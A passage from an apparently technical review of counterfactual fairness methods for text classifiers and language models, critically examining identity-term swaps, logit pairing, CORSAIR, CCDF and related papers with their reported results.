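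*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that even small changes unrelated to gender, such as shifting the colours or blurring the background, affect how much gender bias a benchmark measures in vision-language models. One possible control is to have the editor redraw each face without changing its sex, then count how often the prediction still changes.

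## Toxicity and occupation classifiers: swapping identity terms

You can replace one word in a sentence and leave the rest unchanged, whereas editing a face to change its sex usually changes makeup or other details too. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot et al., 2018) uses such word swaps to test a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" occur often in the comments that human raters labelled toxic, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

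### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues call their criterion counterfactual token fairness, a token being a unit of text, usually a word. It starts from a list of identity terms. Let Φ(x) be the set of texts you can make from a text x by replacing an identity term in it with another one from the list. A classifier f, which outputs a probability, meets the criterion with tolerance ε if

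|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Swapping identity terms doesn't require inferring hidden causes or assuming structural equations. The counterfactual gap is |f(x) − f(x′)| averaged first over each text's swaps, then over all texts. For the pair of sentences above, the difference is 0.96.

The classifiers were convolutional neural networks trained on Wikipedia comments from a public set of 160,000. Garg and colleagues measured fairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. They used 35 terms in training and held out 12 others to test whether a remedy would also work on terms it had not covered. They computed the gap only for comments of up to ten tokens, since swaps in longer texts are more likely to produce nonsense.

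### Hiding, copying and pairing

They compared three remedies, all of which act before or during training. (Another approach subtracts the effect of trigger words from the output of a finished classifier.)

- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The classifier can tell that a comment mentions some identity, but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation trains on swapped copies. It adds versions of the training comments with other identity terms and gives each copy the label of its original.
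- Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier for scoring a comment and its swap differently.

A logit is the log-odds, g(x), that the network computes before converting it into a probability. With logit pairing, training minimises

Σ_x J(f(x), y) + λ Σ_x E|g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions, E is the average over swaps x′ drawn at random from Φ(x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one random swap per comment.

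For the two example sentences, the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty at λ = 1 is 7.8, about twice the ordinary loss of 3.9 for calling the harmless sentence about gay people 98% toxic. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it still applies when the classifier gets both texts right but is more confident about one of them.

The table gives the counterfactual gaps on nontoxic comments. The last two columns give the average difference in true positive and true negative rates between comments that mention different identity terms.

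| | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
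| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Blindness has a gap of zero by construction, and strong logit pairing comes close. Training on swapped copies did little to reduce the gap, and on a set of artificial nontoxic sentences it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. No remedy worked well on new terms. Logit pairing with λ = 5 removed 99% of the gap for the terms used in training but only 16% for the held-out terms, so the classifier had mostly learned to ignore the specific terms it was trained on.

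A classifier can also have a gap of zero and still be wrong. The blind classifier gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a toxicity of 0.61, so it flags both harmless sentences at the 0.5 threshold that Garg and colleagues used. Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave both 0.14. Blindness also widened a difference between religions, because "Christian" was one of the held-out terms. The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04, while the blind one gave them 0.61 and 0.16.

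Garg and colleagues measured overall accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random nontoxic one. It hardly changed, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But that figure covers the whole Wikipedia test set, and most of the loss was on comments that mention an identity. Among these, the methods that reduced the gap recognised more of the nontoxic comments and fewer of the toxic ones. Strong logit pairing also halved the difference in true negative rates between identity terms but increased the difference in true positive rates by about a third.

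### The part of the graph that a swap changes

Let A be the group that a text concerns, T its identity terms and R everything else in it. The classifier reads both parts, so the graph has two paths:

A → T → Ŷ

A → R → Ŷ

A swap sets T to a new value and holds R fixed, so it measures how the classifier responds to the identity terms. The gap can be zero even when there is a strong influence along the second path. R includes the topic, people's names, the writer's dialect and any words that tend to accompany an identity. If you change "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to church", the classifier can still use the word "church".

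Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is narrower than counterfactual fairness in general. But their intervention is well defined because they change a word rather than a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann's objection that race is not a separable trait therefore does not apply.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Replacing "gay" with "straight" in the common insult "That's so gay" produces a harmless remark. A classifier that scores the two sentences equally will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs mainly among toxic comments, so they also trained a classifier with the penalty applied only to nontoxic comments.

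The restriction made little difference. For toxic comments, the gap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the penalty changes how the network represents the words. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for two identity terms was 0.25 in an ordinary classifier and 0.81 with the restricted penalty at λ = 5. Once the vectors for "gay" and "straight" are nearly the same, the network can hardly distinguish the words in any comment.

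Garg and colleagues looked at toxic comments on which the ordinary classifier and the one with λ = 5 disagreed. The ordinary classifier caught 83 of these, and the λ = 5 classifier caught the other 20. One author judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues conclude that these cases explain a large part of the loss in detection, but the 27 make up only a third of the comments the λ = 5 classifier missed. The remaining 56 were toxic whichever group they mentioned, so ignoring identity should not have changed how they were classified.

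In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) tried to filter out asymmetric swaps. If a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, the post is still hateful with "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans", but it doesn't make sense with "women". Their filter computes sentence probabilities with the language model GPT-2 and keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if it is at least as probable as the original x, that is, if P(x′) ≥ P(x). A stereotype about one group usually becomes less probable with another group's name in it, so the filter uses the stereotypes GPT-2 learned in training.

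They applied logit pairing to the remaining swaps and trained BERT on posts from two sites, Gab and Stormfront.

| | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Logit gap, neutral sentences | Logit gap, stereotypical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 73.30 | 78.52 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Identity terms masked | 71.24 | 70.91 | 1.99 | 1.78 |
| Pairing on all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.02 | 77.62 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
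| Pairing on filtered swaps | 73.31 | 81.99 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Filtering avoided the loss of accuracy. For the classifiers trained on Gab, it also more than halved the logit gap on neutral sentences, where a swap should make no difference. However, the gap on stereotypical sentences also fell by two thirds. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, although they filtered because swapping the identity term in such sentences may change the correct answer. The penalty seems to have equalised outputs even on sentences it wasn't applied to, as it did for Garg and colleagues.

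The filter is also unreliable. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The annotators had co-written the paper.

Training on counterfactual texts can also make a classifier treat toxic texts less evenly. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that all of its counterfactually trained classifiers had smaller gaps than the original classifier on nontoxic sentences. On toxic sentences, they matched the original for age and did worse in every other category.

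### Several words at once

Replacing one word in "She is going to church" gives "He is going to church" or "She is going to temple", but not "He is going to temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) generates all three. The method finds every listed word for age, disability, race, nationality, gender or religion, replaces them individually and in combination, and discards implausible sentences using a grammar checker and language models. This addresses part of the problem of correlated words, since "church" can now change together with "Christian".

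Lohia measures bias by the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the predicted label. For a logistic regression trained on a large set of online comments, the flip rate was 3.11% with single swaps and 4.38% with multiple swaps. Some increase was likely because the larger set of swaps includes all of the smaller one, and the added swaps give more chances for the label to change.

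A better comparison uses the same single-word test on both retrained classifiers. Lohia took the swapped texts that had changed the prediction, gave them their original labels, and added them to the training data. This reduced the single-word flip rate from 3.13% to 2.75% when the added texts had one word replaced, and to 2.4% when they had several. Accuracy fell by 3.4% and 3.2%, respectively. The multi-word method reduced flips somewhat more with about the same loss of accuracy, but both losses were large for a drop of less than one percentage point in the flip rate.

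Some of Lohia's swaps should change the classifier's answer. The lists pair "god" with "devil" and, under disability, "help" with "no-help". The retraining tests also replaced words that an explanation tool had marked as important to the prediction, turning a "polite white man" into a "rude black woman". If a classifier that judges the tone of film reviews changes its answer after that edit, the cause may be the change from "polite" to "rude" rather than race or sex. Retraining on the edited copy with the original's label can even teach the classifier to treat "rude" as praise.

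### Predicting occupations from biographies

Most remedies that use copies of a text with identity terms swapped have been tested only with more swaps. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) tests them with swaps and also measures whether they reduce the differences between real groups. Its main dataset, BiasBios, has nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The classifier has to predict each person's occupation from a biography with the job title removed.

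For each occupation y, they compute two gaps in the true positive rate:

Statistical gap: P(Ŷ = y | woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | man, Y = y)

Causal gap: P(Ŷ = y | do(female), Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | do(male), Y = y)

The statistical gap compares different people, such as female surgeons with male surgeons. The causal gap compares two versions of every surgeon's biography, one with female words and one with male words. In these biographies, do(female) and do(male) change pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms but not first names, so under do(male) a nurse called Alice becomes "he" but is still called Alice.

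Chen and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word its own weight, and multiplied the weights of the gender words by a number w. At w = 0 those words have no effect on the prediction, so the causal gap was exactly zero for every occupation, but the statistical gap was still nonzero for most of them. Some of the remaining difference presumably came from names and other wording, along A → R → Ŷ, which the causal gap does not measure. Some may reflect real differences in the work that men and women in an occupation describe.

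The two gaps can have opposite signs. With its original weights, this classifier recognised female DJs 11.5 percentage points less often than male DJs. But it recognised DJs 0.8 points more often when all their biographies were given female words than when they were all given male words. An auditor who looked only at swaps would conclude that the classifier slightly favoured women.

### Balancing the data and swapping the words

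Chen and colleagues compared swapped copies with three ways of balancing the training data. Oversampling adds examples from underrepresented groups, undersampling drops examples from overrepresented ones, and reweighting gives each example a weight based on how common its combination of gender and label is. The table shows results for BERT. The gaps are in percentage points and are root mean squares over the 28 occupations, so positive and negative values do not cancel.

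| Training | Accuracy (%) | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| Oversampling | 95.69 | 6.16 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 94.95 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.51 | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| Swapped copies | 95.65 | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling and copies | 95.67 | 5.49 | 0.12 |
| Undersampling and copies | 95.09 | 4.67 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting and copies | 95.78 | 4.60 | 0.15 |

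Training on swapped copies reduced the causal gap by 90%. This worked much better than it did on Garg and colleagues' toxicity data, although the test used the same substitutions as the training copies. The statistical gap fell by only 13%, which is within the variation between training runs. Reweighting reduced the causal gap by 38% and the statistical gap by 74%. Adding swapped copies to reweighting reduced the causal gap further and left the statistical gap about the same.

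Undersampling lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, with or without copies, probably because it discards data. The other methods stayed within about 0.3 points of ordinary training. Using swapped text only in a language model's pretraining, its earlier, general training, did not help. ALBERT, a model related to BERT, had slightly larger gaps of both kinds when its pretraining included swapped text.

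The two measures conflicted more sharply in a second task, detecting toxic comments that mention women or men. BERT flagged comments about women as toxic 2.8 points less often than comments about men, but changing a comment's gendered words from male to female raised the flagging rate by 0.9 points.

| Training | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | 1.33 |
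| Undersampling | −1.54 | 1.67 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Swapped copies | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Oversampling and copies | −2.09 | 0.18 |
| Undersampling and copies | −1.90 | 0.11 |
| Reweighting and copies | −1.76 | 0.33 |

Each balancing method brought the statistical gap closer to zero and increased the causal gap. Swapped copies reduced the causal gap and increased the statistical gap, although the latter increase was no larger than the variation between runs. All three combinations improved on ordinary training by both measures.

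However, the target for the statistical gap in this task should be about −2.1 points, not zero. Chen and colleagues report that raters labelled 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men toxic in the training data, with similar proportions in the test data, so a perfect classifier would show roughly that gap. Ordinary training misses this target by 0.7 points, and oversampling alone misses it by 0.9 points in the other direction. The combinations come closest, with gaps between −1.8 and −2.1.

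True positive rates avoid the problem of different base rates. BERT recognised toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men. Oversampling reversed this difference, to 2.2 points, and raised the causal gap from 2.3 to 5.2 points. With undersampling and copies together, the true positive rate gap was −1.7 points and the causal gap was 0.1, but the true positive rate gap varied by 1.9 points between runs.

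### When the text contains no identity term

Unlike biographies, which contain pronouns, many texts have no identity term to swap. A classifier can still respond to the author's race, age or gender through the way the author writes. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, call this implicit bias. In their example, two people write that they can't wait to visit a friend's new home. The messages differ only in that one has "Yes" and "going" and the other has "Yup" and "goin", forms that the paper describes as common among African Americans. The classifier labelled the first message positive and the second negative.

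The training sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, and equal numbers from two groups of authors. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones 4 to 1 in one group, and the ratio was reversed in the other. A convolutional network trained on such a set labelled 62.8% of white authors' tweets happy, compared with 30.3% of Black authors' tweets. There were smaller gaps by gender and age when the network was trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user.

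Liu and colleagues then checked which words the classifier relied on. They trained a second network to predict the author's group, and trained an explainer for each network to score how much every word contributed to its prediction. The more unbalanced the training data, the more the two sets of scores overlapped. Both the overlap and the difference in positive predictions between groups were smallest with balanced data. Because the experimenters set the balance themselves, this is good evidence that the imbalance made the classifier rely on words associated with the author's group.

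Their remedy, Debiased-TC, adds a layer that gives each word a weight. Training adjusts these weights to help one network predict the label while making it harder for an adversary to predict the author's group. The method uses no causal graph or counterfactual, but it acts on wording that a swap would leave unchanged. On the sentiment task, it reduced the difference in positive predictions between groups from 32.5 points to 0.7 and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.6%. In hate speech detection, the difference between white and nonwhite authors fell only from 57.9 to 46.5 points.

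The gain in accuracy depends on the test data. The published error rates for the sentiment task imply a test set in which all four combinations of race and label are equally common. On tweets with the same 4-to-1 imbalance as the training data, those error rates would make the ordinary classifier about 71% accurate and Debiased-TC about 64%. As with backdoor adjustment, removing a clue helps if the clue no longer holds in the test data and lowers accuracy if it still does.

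Liu and colleagues also tried reweighting the training examples, which had worked for Chen and colleagues, but found no improvement. For one type of network, the sentiment results with and without weights were identical to two decimal places. The weights probably had no effect on that network's training, which makes the comparison a poor test of reweighting.

### Swaps compared with paraphrases

Large language models raise a further difficulty, because almost any edit to a prompt can change their answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions from MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and in 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence that left the gender alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

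In causal terms, a swap is a compound treatment because it changes both the gender mentioned and the exact wording, and the model may respond to either. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The shares need to match because larger edits have larger effects. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

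They applied this comparison to an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical cases. Only five of 120 tests were significant, and all five concerned more colourful language rather than gender. The comparison can detect strong effects, as it did when the question was whether the patient was male. Swapping gender then changed the answer of the smaller of two models in 87% of cases, far more than paraphrasing did.

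A model may still be biased even if swapping identity terms changes its answers no more than paraphrasing does. There were only 100 medical cases, and Yang and colleagues point out that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which makes this a stricter test for bias. The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 answers in 100 at random and a gender swap changes 15, always by withholding a test from women. Only the swap shows discrimination. Garg and colleagues' gap uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Chen and colleagues' causal gap keeps the sign within each occupation, so random changes tend to cancel.

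Yang and colleagues did find that swapping gender in biographies of professors and nurses shifted predictions in a consistent direction. For Qwen3-32B, changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so this shift seldom changed the answer. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias is real but has little effect on this decision, though it could matter more where the model is less certain.

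### How CAFFE builds its tests

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that tests fairness like any other property of software. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, the preceding conversation, the model and its settings, and the lowest acceptable fairness score. Writing these down makes a test easier to repeat. The framework then works in four steps.

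1. Take a stereotype from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of 1,508 sentence pairs, and reduce it to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men.
2. Have a language model write pairs of prompts on that topic that differ only in the group. Parziale and colleagues settled on twelve pairs per stereotype, because further prompts added little new vocabulary.
3. Send both prompts to the model under test.
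4. Measure how similar the two answers are, and fail the test if the similarity is below the threshold.

With a similarity threshold of 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests, Mistral-7B 89% and Llama 2 93%. These rates depend heavily on the similarity measure. They were computed with latent semantic analysis, which is based on the words that occur together. A measure based on BERT embeddings flagged at most about 6% of GPT-4o mini's answers at the same threshold. Parziale and colleagues compared three measures and chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. This is a weak reason to prefer it, since it may also produce the most false alarms.

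The published evaluation has no paraphrase baseline either. Without one, we can't tell how many of the failures would have occurred if both prompts had mentioned the same group. Many of the prompt pairs are also asymmetric. For example, one pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and straight men, and good answers to the two prompts could differ a great deal. Parziale and colleagues accept that not every difference in meaning is unfair, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester. The failure rates are therefore best read as the share of answers worth checking.

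### Other groups as the baseline

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use a design less prone to both problems. They take 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detection, and fill each with the names of seven groups, one at a time. The correct label is the same for all seven versions. From each group's error rate, they subtract the average error rate of the other six on the same templates. A model's general sensitivity to wording should affect all the groups, so a consistent excess for one group is hard to explain as noise.

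The four language models they tested in September 2026 all had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but swapping only the group changed the verdict on between 0.9% and 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often.

The models also had to give reasons. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught the version about another group. In 22 of these, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, yet cited protected status for the other group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess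 for women remained.

On the full test suite, the models seemed to flag harmless statements about some groups more often than others, largely because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some of the groups. Most of these differences disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates.

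## Text classifiers: subtracting the effect of biased words after training

Garg and colleagues' remedies act before or during training, so an existing classifier has to be retrained. Another approach can work on a trained classifier by subtracting its output for the suspect words alone from its output for the whole text. *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method called CORSAIR.

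### CORSAIR's two masked texts

Qian and colleagues want to remove two biases. Label bias is a tendency to predict the categories that were most common in training. Keyword bias is a learned link between a category and words that should not decide it, such as a link between negative sentiment and the words "black" or "islam". The method has five steps.

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, without trying to prevent either bias.
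2. Run it on the text x to get f(x), a score for each category.
3. Mask every word, which gives the text x̂, and treat the output f(x̂) as the label bias. In practice, CORSAIR feeds in the average features of the training documents instead of a row of masks.
4. Mask only the main content, which gives x̃, and treat f(x̃) as the keyword bias. A text-processing tool called Jieba picks out the main content. On average it selects about 62% of the words and leaves 38% visible.
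5. Subtract both outputs: c(x) = f(x) − λ̂f(x̂) − λ̃f(x̃).

The weights λ̂ and λ̃ control how much of each output to subtract. The following example uses invented logits for a restaurant review, with λ̂ = 0.5 and λ̃ = 1.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, f(x) | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Every word masked, f(x̂) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Main content masked, f(x̃) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After subtraction, c(x) | 0.65 | 0.55 |

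The ordinary classifier calls the review negative by a margin of 0.6. After subtraction it is positive by 0.1.

The two outputs that CORSAIR subtracts overlap. This classifier leans negative by 0.2 on a blank input and by 0.6 when given the context words, so those words account for only 0.4. Pearl defines a direct effect as a difference from a baseline, so the direct effect here would be 0.4. CORSAIR subtracts the full 0.6, which already includes the 0.2, and then subtracts half of the 0.2 again. Well-chosen weights can compensate for the overlap, but λ̃ then no longer measures how much keyword bias the method removed.

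Qian and colleagues try values between −2 and 2 for the two weights on validation data and keep the pair with the best macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

### Results on eleven datasets

Qian and colleagues tested CORSAIR on nine English benchmarks and two collections of Chinese shopping queries. The datasets had between 516 and 234,074 training documents and between 2 and 143 categories. They added CORSAIR to four classifiers: TextCNN, a convolutional network; LECO-EDA, which oversamples rare categories and varies the wording of its training texts; a classifier trained on reweighted examples; and RoBERTa. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets, in percent. Imbalance measures how far the predictions are from giving every category the same probability.

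| Base model | F1 before | F1 after | Label imbalance before | Label imbalance after | Keyword imbalance before | Keyword imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 30.14 | 35.34 | 16.55 | 13.74 | 34.02 | 26.16 |
| LECO-EDA | 45.34 | 46.67 | 9.48 | 10.19 | 24.14 | 22.41 |
| Reweighted | 28.46 | 36.01 | 8.88 | 3.77 | 34.85 | 26.19 |
| RoBERTa | 68.55 | 69.82 | 16.14 | 6.64 | 40.99 | 36.58 |

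The two weakest classifiers gained the most. Much of RoBERTa's average gain of 1.27 points came from a single dataset of financial texts, on which F1 rose from 53.55 to 61.31. Its average gain on the other ten datasets was 0.6 points. Its F1 fell from 87.92 to 86.45 on political news and from 68.76 to 68.10 on computer science papers. Qian and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa overfits when there is little training data, though it improved slightly on a Twitter dataset that was smaller than the computer science one.

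Adding CORSAIR to LECO-EDA, which already balances its training data, slightly raised F1 but also made the predictions slightly more imbalanced across labels.

### A tuned threshold in place of a backdoor adjustment

Qian and colleagues present the first subtraction as backdoor adjustment. Their graph contains the path X ← M → Y, where X is the document's embedding, Y the prediction and M the trained model with its biases. They then write

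P(Y | do(X)) = f(x̂)

But CORSAIR uses only one output for a masked text, with no recorded confounder or sum over its values. That output is the same for every document, so it cannot be the effect of any particular document. CORSAIR also treats P(y | do(x)) as the bias and subtracts it, whereas in backdoor adjustment it is the desired prediction. After training, M no longer varies, so it cannot confound anything.

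With two categories, subtracting a constant only moves the decision threshold and cannot change how documents rank against each other. If λ̃ were zero in the restaurant example, the classifier would label a review negative only if its negative score exceeded its positive score by more than 0.1, instead of by any amount. Choosing λ̂ for the best F1 therefore amounts to choosing a threshold for the best F1, a common technique for unbalanced data that needs no causal graph.

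The keyword subtraction varies between documents, so it can do more than move a threshold. But its weight is also tuned for F1 and can be negative. With λ̃ = −1, CORSAIR would add the supposed bias to its prediction, which would become more negative for the restaurant review. A gain in F1 with a weight of either sign shows that the masked output contains information useful for classification, but not that the classifier relies less on irrelevant words.

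Removing one part of the method at a time gave mixed results. For the reweighted classifier, F1 fell from 36.01 to 30.05 without the keyword subtraction, which therefore contributed most of the gain. For LECO-EDA, F1 fell from 46.67 to 40.82 without the label subtraction, below the 45.34 it scored without CORSAIR. Tuning λ̃ alone could have set it to zero and kept the original classifier, so either the weight was not tuned again or it fitted the validation data poorly.

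Qian and colleagues also tried training TextCNN on c(x) directly, with the subtraction built into the network. Its F1 converged to that of the ordinary classifier. During training, a network can adjust f(x) so that c(x) still fits the biased data, much as the vision models in the previous cases can learn to compensate for a fixed average. CORSAIR works only because it applies the subtraction after training, when the network can no longer adjust to it.

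The imbalance figures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance between the classifier's predictions and a uniform distribution. The paper calls this a measure of unfairness, but it involves no sensitive attribute and compares no groups. A useless classifier that gave every text a 50% chance of belonging to each of two categories would have an imbalance of zero, while one that was always certain and always right could have an imbalance of 21.58%, the maximum for two categories with natural logarithms. RoBERTa's keyword imbalance is exactly 21.58% on all four two-category datasets, including one on which its F1 is 88.71%, so in those cases the measure seems to reflect confidence rather than bias. Subtraction often brings the category scores closer together, as it did for the restaurant review, and so lowers the imbalance whether or not the subtracted words were biased.

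CORSAIR also has no step that identifies words for sensitive groups. If Jieba classifies "islam" as main content, the word is masked in x̃, so subtracting f(x̃) does not remove its influence on f(x).

### CCDF and the direct effect of trigger words

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, present CCDF, a method for detecting toxic language that starts from a list of trigger words. They test it on texts that mention particular groups. They argue that a trigger word has both a useful and a misleading effect. In their Twitter data, 76% of tweets containing "black" are labelled toxic, as are more than 90% of those containing certain swear words. A swear word is good evidence of toxicity when it is aimed at another user, but not when it appears in a complaint about the weather. CCDF is meant to subtract the effect a word has regardless of context and keep the effect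 that depends on context.

The classifier has three branches:

- The sentence branch reads the whole text, X.
- The word branch reads only the trigger words, B.
- The combined branch reads E, a mixture of the two in which the trigger words affect how much weight each part of the sentence gets.

In the graph, X and B both have arrows to E, and all three have arrows to the output Y. Writing a star for a branch that receives no input, Lu and colleagues define

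Total effect: Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

Direct effect of the trigger words: Y(e\*, x\*, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

Debiased score: Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b)

The third line is the first minus the second. To compute its last term, CCDF runs the word branch as usual and replaces the outputs of the other two branches with constants. Unlike CORSAIR, CCDF therefore needs a specially built classifier, even though the subtraction happens after training.

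How much the subtraction removes depends on how the branches combine. Lu and colleagues multiply them:

Z = tanh(Y_e) · tanh(Y_x) · tanh(Y_b)

Y(e, x, b) = log(Z / (1 + Z))

As printed, the formula has no value when Z is negative, so suppose all the factors are positive. Let t stand for each tanh, k for the constants that replace t_e and t_x, and Z\* for the product with those constants. The debiased score then becomes

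log(t_e t_x / (k_e k_x)) + log((1 + Z\*) / (1 + Z))

The word branch now appears only in the second term, which always lies between −0.69 and 0.69, so the subtraction has nearly the same effect as removing the branch.

Most of the benefit probably comes from training, when the word branch can learn the link between trigger words and toxicity, leaving less of it for the other branches to learn. The gender entries had the same effect on Landeiro and Culotta's word weights. LMixin, an earlier method in the comparison, also trains a separate branch on the trigger words and discards it at prediction time. CCDF is more similar to LMixin than its causal notation suggests, and the clearest difference between them is the combined branch.

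Some direct influence of the trigger words also remains, because they are part of the sentence and the sentence branch can still learn to react to them, even though B and X are separate inputs in the graph.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy by group

Lu and colleagues trained on tweets and tested on 12,893 other tweets. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy was 94.04% before subtracting the effect of biased words and 94.05% after. The table shows the results, in percent, for texts with three kinds of trigger word.

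| Trigger words in the text | Texts | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive identity terms, such as "gay" | 602 | 8.40 | 2.85 | 90.10 | 85.91 |
| Offensive identity terms | 553 | 81.00 | 71.43 | 98.60 | 97.69 |
| Other offensive words | 3,236 | 63.40 | 57.23 | 97.00 | 97.12 |

For non-offensive identity terms, two thirds of the false positives disappeared, but F1 fell by more than four points. The classifier must therefore have missed more toxic texts. The published rates are consistent with a group of 309 toxic and 293 harmless texts, and these totals allow approximate counts to be calculated for all three language models.

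| Model | Harmless texts flagged, before | Harmless texts flagged, after | Toxic texts missed, before | Toxic texts missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27 | 12 | 38 | 54 |
| RoBERTa-base | 25 | 8 | 36 | 70 |
| RoBERTa-large | 30 | 11 | 33 | 64 |

With RoBERTa-base, CCDF flagged 17 fewer harmless texts but missed 34 more toxic ones. The net loss of 17 correct decisions is about 0.1% of the test set, small enough for gains elsewhere to hide it. Some of the missed texts presumably attack the people whose identity they mention, so the groups that CCDF protects from false alarms may also face more undetected abuse.

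By comparison, masking the trigger words during training reduced the false positive rate only to 5.30%, but F1 fell by just half a point, to 89.60. InvRat, which trains for predictions that stay the same with or without information about which trigger words are present, reached a false positive rate of 3.40% and an F1 of 85.50. Both results are close to CCDF's, although InvRat is not designed to keep a useful effect. CCDF had a higher F1 on the whole test set, 91.86 compared with 91.00.

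The improvement for offensive identity terms rests on very few texts. Almost all the published false positive rates for this group are multiples of one fourteenth, or averages of such multiples over three runs, which suggests that the group contains only 14 harmless texts. The fall from 81.00% to 71.43% would then mean one or two fewer texts were wrongly flagged. Lu and colleagues introduce the problem with a slur that Black speakers also use in a friendly way, but CCDF still flagged about ten of the 14 harmless texts in this group.

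Lu and colleagues tested the same classifiers on a new domain, 6,000 sentences that people had written to fool a toxicity filter. Only 600 were toxic, and many of those contained no insult. Accuracy rose from 92.19% to 92.39%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that never flags anything would reach 90%. F1 rose from 81.78 to 86.12, and the other two language models also improved by about four points. Lu and colleagues call this a weighted F1, but the usual weighted F1 could not be below about 86 at 92% accuracy, so these scores are best compared only with each other.

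With the combined branch alone, the false positive rate for non-offensive identity terms was 7.64%, hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 8.40%. Adding the word and sentence branches lowered it to 2.85%. Removing only the sentence branch raised the rate only slightly, to 3.04%, but lowered F1 on the new domain by nearly two points.

Lu and colleagues count markers of African American English among the causes of bias, but their tests do not cover dialect, and they acknowledge that they did not investigate bias against whole sentences written in it. CCDF can subtract the effect of a word only if the word is on its list. Spellings such as "goin", which changed a sentiment classifier's prediction in *The Authors Matter*, would stay in the sentence branch unless someone had listed them. The list may also differ from the words that a given classifier has learned to weight too heavily.

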